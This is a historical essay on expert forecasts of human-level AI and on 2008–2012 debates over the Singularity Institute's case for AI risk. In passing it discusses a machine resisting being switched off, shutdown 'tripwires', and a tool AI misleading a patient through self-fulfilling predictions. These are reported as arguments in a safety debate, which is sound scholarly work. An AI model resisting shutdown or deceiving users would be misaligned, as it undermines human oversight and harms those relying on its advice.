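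FHI's conference shows how much non-response could shift a median. If the 35 people who replied were 41% of those present, about 50 of the roughly 85 attendees did not reply. Among those who gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, a quarter chose 2040 or earlier, half 2050 or earlier, and three-quarters 2080 or earlier.

If 28 of the 50 people who did not reply would have answered "after 2080" or "never", and the other 22 had the same range of opinions as the 35 who replied, the median would move considerably. Three-quarters of the 35 respondents and these 22, or about 43 people, would name a year up to 2080. The remaining 14 and the 28 sceptics make 42, so the median of all 85 would be about 2080, 30 years later than the published figure.

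If the 28 missing people had been enthusiasts who expected human-level AI before 2040, the median would have moved only to about 2040. The same number of sceptics would have moved it three times as far, because the later answers were more spread out.

Nonresponse is a worse problem for the 100 most-cited authors, because the 71 who didn't reply could have put the median almost anywhere. Müller and Bostrom's claim that "the experts think" superintelligence is likely within a few decades is too strong for such a sample.

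### The odds on Watson

On 16 January 2011, guests at FHI's conference estimated the probability that IBM's Watson would beat the two *Jeopardy!* champions in February. The median was 64.5%, and the answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Philosophers were the most doubtful, with a median of 50%, although the differences between professions were too small to mean much. One person confused a practice match with the real one and thought Watson had already won.

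Watson won easily. That result is consistent with a forecast of 64.5%, and one match can't show whether a group's probabilities are reliable. Still, most of the respondents had thought about AI a good deal, and Watson already existed and had won most of its practice games. If they were so unsure about a quiz match one month away, their dates for human-level AI, which had not yet been invented, could easily be wrong by decades.

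Muehlhauser suspected that many forecasters had no real basis for a date. They may have picked something between ten and fifty years away because ten seems too soon when nobody knows how to build the machine, and more than fifty seems overconfident when nobody can name a specific obstacle. By his reading of the published forecasts, the median date had moved later by about one year for every year that passed. He also pointed out that the medians were close to the dates Moravec and Kurzweil had derived from computing power. This may not be independent support, since many respondents had probably heard of those dates.

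### Kurzweil, Legg and Yudkowsky

Kurzweil's predictions were the best known. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and put the singularity in 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He told the AI@50 audience that they could be confident a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, but many disagreed.

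The veterans of the 1956 workshop who spoke at AI@50 disagreed about the prospects for human-level AI. McCarthy thought it was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge expected that by then computers would plan more and have something like feelings, but would remain below the human level. Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff thought that really smart machines were not far off, and that the danger was political, because computers gave individuals and governments so much power to misuse.

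Legg later told TIME that he had arrived at his forecast as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and had never changed his mind. He restated it on his blog at the end of each year. In his December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave more precise estimates. He thought the most likely year for human-level AI was about 2025, the average of his distribution was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He used a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of later dates, so its median falls between the most likely year and the average. If he measured from 2009, the median, his 50% date, was about 2027.

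This was a narrow range for a machine that nobody knew how to build. In the first comment, Carl Shulman asked whether most people with comparable knowledge would have estimates so closely clustered. In 2011 Legg gave Kruel the dates 2018, 2028 and 2050. The middle date was almost the same as before, but he now left a 10% chance that human-level AI would come after 2050, whereas his earlier range had left little chance of its arriving after 2036. That December he also predicted that somebody would build an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and to be able to solve simple problems that were new to it.

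Many AI researchers thought his dates absurd. According to Legg, the neural network researchers Hinton and Bengio both considered him "pretty crazy".

Yudkowsky's early forecasts for his own project were bolder still. In 2001 the Singularity Institute guessed on its website that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending on funding. The institute later stopped offering such dates, and an acquaintance who discussed the subject with Yudkowsky in 2014 recalled that he did not expect general AI within 20 years. Readers who had followed him since 2001 had good reason to distrust the first forecast, but by around 2010 the institute's case no longer depended on it.

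### Hanson's question about the past

Hanson doubted that anyone could give a sensible answer when directly asked when human-level AI would arrive. In the summer of 2012 he returned to a conference on reasoning with probabilities, a field he had worked in as an AI researcher two decades earlier. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he estimated that in those 20 years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field for as long roughly agreed.

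If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years, and continues at the same speed, the time remaining is

*t*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

With *t* = 20, an answer of 10% implies another 180 years, and 5% implies another 380. Hanson concluded more cautiously that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and possibly many centuries.

Robin Hanson kept asking experts he met how far their fields had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studied reasoning by analogy, said 5%. Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, which involves storing facts so that a program can reason with them. Neither had noticed any acceleration. The next year Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, which implies another 80 years at that rate. Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training, which implies more than 1,900. Boi Faltings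 said that programs in his field, constraint satisfaction, were already better than people 20 years earlier. These programs solve puzzles such as fitting a school timetable around everyone's requirements. The full list is in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

The method is attractive because people answer from experience. A researcher who has spent 20 years on language programs knows how much those programs have improved, but has no such knowledge of 2050. Hanson also thought that people were overconfident about abstract and distant events, and that they gave different dates if a pollster rephrased the question, for example by asking when most people would lose their jobs (AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). The AI@50 answers support his point about rephrasing.

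But Hanson's question still requires a guess about the future, because the share of progress already made depends on how much remains. The experts could judge past progress from experience, but nobody had seen human-level AI, so they had to estimate the remaining distance by intuition. The sample was also small and informal, and Hanson doesn't mention whether he told people his own figure before they gave theirs.

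The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of constant speed. If each 20-year period instead brought twice as much progress as the one before, a field that covered 10% in the first period would cover 20% in the second and 40% in the third, and would need 7.5 years of the fourth to finish. It would reach human level about 48 years after the experts answered, around 2060, instead of 180 years. A field that covered 5% in the first period would take about 66 years instead of 380. Modest acceleration would therefore bring the dates implied by Hanson's respondents close to the mid-century dates in the other polls.

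Hanson had evidence against this in 2012. Computers had become at least 10,000 times faster over those 20 years, yet the people he asked that year had noticed no acceleration. But he got his first answers just before Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest, and some people he asked in later years did report faster progress.

Experience may also matter. A larger group answered a similar question in a later survey, in 2016, and their answers implied a median wait of 36 years from 2020. The answers of the eight people with at least 20 years in their field implied 142 years, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. Hanson had spoken only to veterans. Veterans may have judged better because they had seen more, or they may have averaged recent fast progress with many slow years.

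His conclusion also depends on how many fields have to reach human level. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when half of them had reached that level. It could come sooner if a few abilities were enough or if one general method improved many fields together, and later if some essential field didn't exist yet.

### Mid-century dates and the lack of concern

The polls suggest that many people expected human-level AI around 2050, so a distant expected date doesn't easily explain why so few worked on its dangers in 2010. A researcher who was 35 in 2010 would be 75 in 2050, with children in mid-career.

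People close to the AI safety community gave much the same dates. Kruel put his questions to *LessWrong* readers in a post titled *Survey*. Eleven of them answered the question about a 50% chance, and their median was 2050, counting one answer of "never". In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the experts in his own survey gave too little probability to late dates. He thought a 10% chance that human-level AI would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. Although he was one of the people most worried about superintelligence, he was less confident than the median respondent that human-level AI would come this century.

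Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and to estimate how it would affect humanity. The 29 most-cited authors who replied gave, on average, a 60% chance of a good or extremely good result, 13% of a bad one, and 8% of an "existential catastrophe". The average for catastrophe was 24% in the AGI group and 6% among the Greek researchers. A few people with high estimates may have raised these averages. But if the danger doesn't depend on the date, the most-cited authors' 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and 8% chance of catastrophe together imply about a 4% chance that machines built by then would prove catastrophic. They also gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, only 11 years after they answered.

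Kruel's experts gave a median date of 2035 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, the earliest of any poll in the table, yet most of them seem to have found human extinction by AI implausible. In the replies quoted in AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Brandon Rohrer put the probability below 1%, Tim Finin put it at 0.001, and Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Kruel had asked them to suppose that somebody had built a self-modifying AI without proof that it was safe, so their low figures didn't depend on doubts about whether such a machine would exist. Michael Dyer, an exception, was certain that people would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

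The date people expected human-level AI still mattered to some of them. At FHI's conference, those who gave a later date for a 10% chance of it were much more likely to expect a neutral outcome, with a correlation of 0.8. We can't tell from the poll whether they cared less because the machine seemed remote or had some other reason for both answers. If the 50 people at AI@50 who answered "never" meant that no machine could ever do what people do, they had no reason to study the risk.

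Legg told Kruel that the main obstacle to research on the risks was cultural rather than financial. He expected the subject to stay on the fringe until people took the idea of human-level AI within their own lifetimes more seriously. Many of the researchers who answered these polls had predicted human-level AI within their lifetimes, but writing "2050" on a questionnaire didn't commit them to changing what they worked on.

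## Why most researchers and donors set the idea aside, 2008–2012

Surveys from 2005 to 2013 recorded when people expected human-level AI, but not why so few respondents worked on its dangers. The best evidence on that question comes from a handful of people who argued publicly with the Singularity Institute. They knew the idea better than most AI researchers, who ignored it without giving reasons. Some thought human-level AI was too remote to worry about. Others expected it this century but thought the institute exaggerated the danger, and still others accepted the danger but doubted that the institute could reduce it.

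### Uncertainty about the date

In 2009 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed superhuman AI with Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation. Aaronson knew of no principle that ruled it out, but he said his "uncertainty was in the exponent". He didn't know even roughly how long it would take and thought thousands of years plausible, a claim he repeated when Yudkowsky reacted with disbelief.

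He made a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay he wrote after reading Kurzweil's book. He accepted that people might build superintelligent machines within a century, but he thought this was less likely than enthusiasts supposed and didn't justify neglecting war, poverty, disease or climate change.

Uncertainty of this kind doesn't justify ignoring the near future. Suppose that someone in 2009 expected the wait *T* to last between 10 and 10,000 years, and thought each tenfold range (10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000) equally likely. If the probability is also spread evenly over the exponent within each range, the chance that the wait ends within *t* years is

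P(*T* ≤ *t*) = (log₁₀ *t* − 1)/3.

The median wait is about 316 years, but the chance of superhuman AI is 16% within 30 years and 33% within a century. Raising the upper limit to a million years still leaves a 20% chance within a century. These limits are only illustrative, but the calculation shows that someone who sincerely says "perhaps thousands of years" can still have good reason to prepare for a much earlier date.

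Aaronson came to a similar conclusion after critics revived the recording in 2023. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he wrote that he should have taken more seriously the prospect of AI transforming civilisation within the next decade. He thought his mistake was to demand proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay much the same.

Aaronson still defended part of his old position. Yudkowsky had seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Progress came instead from making neural networks larger, and neither Aaronson nor Yudkowsky had expected that to work so well. Kurzweil had foreseen more of it, but Aaronson thought his dates were too precise to have come from any sound method. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. He had a fair excuse for failing to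 forecast the date, but not for treating an unknown date as a distant one.

Aaronson asked his readers whether, in 2010, they had foreseen the AI boom. Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, answered, "Of course not." He and his colleagues had thought they understood learning reasonably well, and their theory implied that no method could bring such progress in the foreseeable future. He had thought radically new methods might take 100 or even 1,000 years. Peter Norvig, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic but admitted that Kurzweil's record was better than his own. These recollections come from people who chose to comment more than a decade later, but Belkin's answer suggests that some researchers were confident because of a scientific theory that turned out to be wrong, and not only because they disliked prophecy.

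### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*, in response to Kurzweil, who expected the singularity in 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough because somebody also had to write the software. According to a summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought this software could come from understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

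Allen and Greaves's best-known argument was about understanding the brain. They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" (quoted by Kling in *The Complexity Brake*). They thought the brain was an extreme case because evolution had shaped each of its structures for a particular job. Closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons, so the brain was getting harder to understand as people learned more. Allen and Greaves supposed that a singularity might happen one day, but expected it to be "a very long time coming" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*).

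A week later, in *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, even though Allen had adapted its title. Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and had not addressed the book's arguments. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's basic design must be simpler than Allen thought, because the genome that specifies it contains a limited amount of information.

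Readers on *LessWrong* raised a different and more serious objection. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one of them agreed with an earlier critic that Allen focused too much on copying human intelligence. The complexity brake slows people who must understand the brain before they can build a mind. It was a good argument against Kurzweil's timetable, because he expected brain scans to supply the missing algorithms, but it has much less force against a machine that engineers design or train without copying the brain.

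Allen and Greaves did not challenge most of the Singularity Institute's case. The institute already thought that AI depended more on insight into software than on faster chips, and it did not claim to know when advanced AI would arrive. A reader could accept everything in Allen and Greaves's article and still worry about what would happen once the software existed.

### The view from the laboratory

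Other researchers judged the idea by their own experience of building programs. In January 2013 the philosopher Huw Price argued in the *New York Times* that the dangers of superintelligent machines deserved study. He admitted that people might never work out how the brain works, or that biology might already have reached some maximum of intelligence, but he asked readers whether they would bet their grandchildren on either possibility.

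In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) replied that he was "not remotely worried about this". He had spent many months working on an AI algorithm with an evolutionary element, and he felt that this made his pessimism about AI informed. The members of Horvitz's 2009 panel had reasoned similarly when they found no current project likely to produce a self-improving system.

Such experience is good evidence about the methods a researcher has tried, but poor evidence about methods that other people have yet to try. Dechter had probably learned more about the difficulty of AI from those months than most philosophers ever would. But Price was asking whether a small or uncertain chance of catastrophe deserved attention, and failing to make one algorithm work can't show that the chance is negligible.

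### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself, so he could not dismiss the danger by saying that AI was remote. He said that as the Singularity Institute's director of research he had directed only his OpenCog project, and that the two had drifted apart after Vassar took over the institute. In autumn 2010 his blog post about his current project drew hostile comments from people influenced by the institute. Some hoped the work would fail so that he wouldn't kill everyone. One told him that going ahead without complete certainty of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

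On 29 October Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave his answer. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. The "Scary Idea" was the much stronger claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related subjects and had found no clear argument for this claim. He therefore put one together from what he had heard and read:

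1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself rapidly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the machine is provably friendly from the start, this process will very probably produce one that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

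He found the first premise plausible but wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other minds. He rejected the second because human values had already taken many forms and seemed robust. On the third, he accepted that an explosion was possible but thought it very unlikely before a machine had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth was.

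Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a useful AGI safe. A mathematical proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists may later revise. It also needs a precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into one. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might permit such a proof, but it needed far too much computation to build. He suspected that any highly intelligent machine with realistic resources would be unpredictable to some degree.

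He proposed instead that researchers build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video-game characters, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. People could then decide whether to build a superhuman machine, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. He thought delay would also do harm, because people were dying every day of diseases that AGI might help to cure. He worried more about malicious people misusing early systems than about a sudden explosion.

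Goertzel was right to separate what might happen from what probably would. He was also largely right that the institute had not set out its case in one place. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and Omohundro's paper each made part of the case, but neither showed that catastrophe was nearly certain. Still, if Goertzel didn't know the odds of a bad outcome, he couldn't say they were low. His experiments would be safe only if early systems stayed weak enough for people to study and correct them. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about how suddenly a machine could become powerful, a question Yudkowsky had debated with Hanson in 2008.

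In January 2012 Muehlhauser listed several beliefs he thought he and Goertzel shared, including that AGI was likely this century, that it was a potential existential risk, and that a good result would take careful effort (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). They disagreed about whether intelligence limits the goals a machine can have. Goertzel said that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse struck him as a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel admitted that he was reporting an intuition.

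### What a donor could expect to achieve

Readers had repeatedly asked Karnofsky's charity evaluator, GiveWell, about the institute. In June 2010 he summarised his views in a short blog post, *Singularity Summit*. He believed AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

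In the comments he described one common argument for donating as a form of "Pascal's Mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Nick Beckstead, the Rutgers doctoral student, replied that low odds alone don't make a mugging. A voter in an American swing state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and many people still think voting worthwhile. If a donor had the same chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected reduction would be

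10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion. With about seven billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving seven lives, without counting future generations. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could achieve this much.

Karnofsky answered that he too would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but said he had no basis for any figure. Beckstead thought people could often be confident of a minimum probability even when they couldn't name an exact one. Karnofsky said he couldn't comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold.

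Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity that tried to prevent extinction ended up causing it. His point weakens Beckstead's argument, because a minimum chance of success doesn't show that a donation helps if the chance of harm may be as high or higher. The worry was reasonable because the institute hoped to build a superintelligent machine one day.

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they told him that they too rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified supporting their work, though their supporters often relied on it. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had based their case mainly on the size of the stakes.

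In the interview, Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he doubted that the institute's work would help. He explained why in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn that May. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly, but he conceded that nobody knew when anyone would need them (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Karnofsky replied that this was his concern, and that some of the institute's work seemed to him like trying to design Facebook before people used the internet, or even before the computer existed.

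The comparison fits work that depends on the details of a future machine, such as designing a tripwire, which is hard to do without knowing what it must monitor. It fits general questions less well, such as why a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off. Omohundro and Armstrong had made some progress on that question without knowing how anyone would build the machine. Legg had also argued that making AI friendly might take longer than building it, in which case researchers who waited for the design would start too late.

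### Tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections at length in an essay posted on *LessWrong* that May. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute built a superintelligent machine with a goal it believed to be friendly, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the supporting argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, and the institute would have no chance to correct its plan after the first real test. The programmer Wei Dai had made a similar point about cryptography, where experts still found errors in supposed proofs of security after decades of practice.

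Karnofsky thought there was a safer way to use advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He called such a program a tool. Both tools and agents can begin with the same calculation. If *D* is the available data and *P* is whatever the user wants to maximise, the program looks for the action

*A*\* = argmax *P*(*A*, *D*).

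An agent then carries out *A*\*, whereas a tool explains *A*\* to a person, who decides what to do. Karnofsky argued that programmers could nearly always leave out the instruction to act, that a tool would not try to deceive anyone, and that people could use it to study friendliness before they built an agent. He complained that the institute had never explained why AGI would have to be an agent. Omohundro had simply defined an AI as a system that tries to achieve goals by acting in the world.

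Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that the safety of a tool depended on details that the word "explains" left out. A program might recommend a DNA sequence and report that it codes for a protein that cures cancer. If no human expert could check this, people would have to trust the advice. If its designers rewarded it for giving users accurate beliefs, it might choose self-fulfilling predictions. In an example adapted from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program says that death is certain because it predicts that the patient will then give up on life.

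Yudkowsky also doubted that a powerful planner could be as simple as Karnofsky described. Computer scientists had taken about 30 years to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. He argued that a machine that could beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, and that building it safely would require much the same skills as building a safe agent.

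He added that most software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy shares in microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. In a comment on the essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator said he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

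Karnofsky had anticipated that some people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He argued that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of friendliness, so the world would need security measures to stop them. That is a good objection to the institute's plan, but it also means that tool AI alone can't remove the danger. Yudkowsky's complaint that McCarthy, Minsky and Good had not thought of tools may excuse the institute for not discussing them, but it doesn't show that tools would be unsafe. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents.

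Karnofsky's last substantive objection was that the institute's scenario required too many things to go as it imagined. Specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that earlier theories became useless. Programmers might also make their systems friendly simply by trying to make them useful, since they judged a program such as Apple's assistant Siri by how well it helped people. He saw a greater than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He gave no calculation for this figure or for his 90% chance of catastrophe.

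### Judging the institute by its record

Much of the essay was about the institute itself. Karnofsky had already asked in 2011 for achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications and commercial products. The staff told him that Yudkowsky had once worked on a new programming language, Flare, but had decided it was the wrong problem. They also feared that publishing useful discoveries about AGI would help people building it carelessly. Karnofsky suggested that people with real insight into AGI could develop something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software.

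In 2012 Karnofsky still thought that the institute should have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued such important claims well. Its supporters mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had heard both men speak at Singularity Summits and suspected that they disagreed with its main ideas. Tallinn had offered a better example when he quoted Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, as telling the 2011 Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right".

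Karnofsky also saw no evidence for the belief, common among the institute's supporters, that they reasoned better than other people. He had enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with most of what he read, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which would not prove that their author could play. He worried that supporters blamed disagreement on other people's inferior reasoning instead of improving their own arguments. The large theft of 2009 troubled him as well. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating.

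Muehlhauser, who had become executive director only months earlier, agreed that Karnofsky's complaints about the institute's past competence were generally correct, and that it had not answered several of his other complaints in clear writing. Three or four people now regularly checked the institute's bank accounts. When Muehlhauser telephoned its advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

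These failings mattered a great deal to donors, because a charity that loses a fifth of its income to theft may waste the next donation too, however important its cause. They are much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. One reader noted that the institute had neglected the basic books on running a charity, and suggested that it might also have neglected the basics where it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. That is a reason to check its technical claims carefully, but it doesn't show which of them are false.

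Although Karnofsky rejected the institute in 2012, he still called the reduction of existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it. He suggested that donors who cared about it could put money aside in a fund until a better organisation appeared.

### Guilt by association

Many outsiders came across the idea through Kurzweil. When the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he took Yudkowsky for one of Kurzweil's disciples, and the conversation went badly. Yudkowsky later explained the differences in Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He didn't think anyone could predict the date of AI from the growth of computing power, and he didn't expect neuroscience to supply the design of the first powerful AI. He also thought it was false to tell people they were on course for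 wonderful times. By then he had stopped using the word "singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* described the same confusion from a reader's side. The commenter had first come across the singularity in something like Wikipedia's list of pseudosciences. Because the article was full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, the commenter dismissed the whole group of ideas, while still believing that people could build AI and that it would have a profound effect. Nobody knows how many others did the same. The institute had encouraged the association with Kurzweil by giving him a place on its advisory board and at its summits.

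Horgan had called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracted people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to settle a factual question by psychoanalysing the people who asked it. He argued that some people would be escapist whether or not a machine could rapidly improve itself, so their escapism was weak evidence either way. The sensible approach, in his view, was to investigate directly whether a machine could do this.

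Yudkowsky was right about the logic, but most people can't examine every strange claim they hear, and it's quicker to judge a claim by the people and ideas associated with it. Transhumanists also hoped for immortality and tiny robots that could make almost anything, and films had made killer machines familiar as entertainment. A busy scientist who put AI risk in the same category may have saved time on average. But this shortcut fails when an eccentric group makes a sound argument, and someone relying on it wouldn't know that it had failed.

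The Singularity Institute's staff had few academic qualifications, and other scholars had barely cited its papers. Publication in a good journal would have shown that at least a few experts had looked for mistakes. Without it, a sceptic had to search through Yudkowsky's many blog posts. Goertzel and Karnofsky had both read a great deal of this material and still complained that they couldn't find a clear statement of the argument. Their complaint was partly about substance, because an argument that nobody has written down carefully is hard to check.

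Some *LessWrong* readers also discussed whether the institute resembled a cult. One complaint was that supporters' money went mostly to its leaders and their associates. Others replied that a research group has little to spend money on besides researchers. The leader's ambition to save the world invited the comparison, but few cults would publish criticism like Karnofsky's on their own website and answer it in detail, as the institute did.

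These social explanations have become standard in later accounts. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically A Book Review*, for example, describes AI safety as originally the "hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists". Horgan's mistake about Kurzweil is on record, as are Karnofsky's complaints about achievements. But the claim that such associations put off AI researchers in general is an inference, since hardly any researcher gave them as a reason at the time.

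### Experts watching other experts

Karnofsky openly relied on other people's judgment. In 2011 he told the institute that his own intuitions mattered little because he knew so little about AI. He looked to people who should have known more, and found that the more famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments. Among people he knew personally, those who seemed best placed to judge mostly disagreed with the institute for the same reasons he did. By 2012 he had talked to enough people on both sides to trust his own objections more.

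Relying on expert opinion was a sensible way for a non-expert to begin, but how much he could learn from it depended on how many of the experts had studied the argument. Suppose that an expert who examines the argument carefully will reject it 80% of the time if it is wrong and 40% if it is right. Each independent rejection then doubles the odds that the argument is wrong, and ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If only one expert examined it and the other nine followed the first, the ten rejections together only double the odds. An outsider who sees only that ten experts are unconcerned can't tell which of these happened.

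The second case was probably closer to the truth in 2010. Most AI researchers had not read Omohundro or Yudkowsky, and Horvitz and Selman's report on the 2009 panel contained no argument that others could check. Nobody recorded how often researchers relied on one another's lack of concern. The clearest example of this kind of deference concerns a related question. Aaronson recalled thinking in 2014 that it should be possible to build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know.

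The evidence that AI risk was bad for a career is even weaker. Karnofsky noticed in 2010 that many people laughed at the subject, and Legg said that even Hinton and Bengio had thought his timelines crazy. None of these people described anyone losing a job or a grant over it, though a young researcher who wanted a permanent post could easily have decided to keep quiet. There is also some evidence against it. The institute told Karnofsky in 2011 that Google had hired a friend of its community for an AGI team and might soon hire another. Looks praised Yudkowsky in front of an academic audience while leading AGI work at Google.

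Fear of ridicule probably kept some researchers silent, but many who ignored the risk sincerely didn't believe in it. By 2015 prominent researchers were discussing the danger openly, so it had become easier to admit worry. But Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion.

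## From a fringe concern to a research field, 2011–2015

In May 2012 Karnofsky advised donors not to support the Singularity Institute. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, put $1.2 million into research on the risks of advanced AI. By then Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the leading AI textbook, had signed an open letter calling for such research. Between 2012 and 2015, neural networks started to work, Bostrom published a bestseller, and several famous people said that AI frightened them. Because these events came so close together, their order is some of the best evidence of what caused the change.

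### Oxford turns to AI

The Future of Humanity Institute changed course before any of this happened. Its conference in January 2011 began with a day on the unity of consciousness and another on unusual kinds of intelligence, according to the programme on the institute's website. The third day was about machines. Bostrom spoke on "the control problem", Hassabis on how to build AGI by combining neuroscience with machine learning, and Yudkowsky on why friendly AI is "not that simple". On the last day, participants discussed roughly 125 pages of Bostrom's manuscript, which they had to read beforehand. The sessions ranged from the period before an intelligence explosion to its "Default Outcomes".

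Sandberg gives two reasons for the turn to AI. First, FHI's work on human enhancement was ending, and its likely effects over the next few years looked small beside those of AI or a global catastrophe. Second, Bostrom's chapter on AI had outgrown the book he was planning. Neither reason depended on recent progress in AI. The conference guests' median estimate for human-level AI was 2050, so most of them weren't responding to an imminent threat either.

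The Oxford Martin School supported the new direction with £1.2 million for research from 2012 to 2014 on the long-term effects of future technology. In January 2012 Sandberg sent the extropians list an advertisement for a three-year fellowship in "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI", with a salary of £29,099 to £39,107 (Sandberg 2012). That December FHI held a conference on the risks of AGI jointly with the AGI researchers' annual meeting, according to the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the keynote at another FHI conference in September 2013.

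### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

Muehlhauser took over the Singularity Institute from Vassar around the end of 2011. During 2012 he set up a donor database, brought in standard accounting practices and began tracking the cost of each large project. The institute had still not had an independent audit when Karnofsky published his criticism. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, its staff explained that they were hiring a bookkeeper to get the accounts ready for one. They had expected the 2009 theft to put donors off, but had reported it anyway. When a reader recommended *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, Yudkowsky replied that he had read it in 2000, when he was founding the institute, so the institute had apparently lacked someone to act on such advice more than the advice itself.

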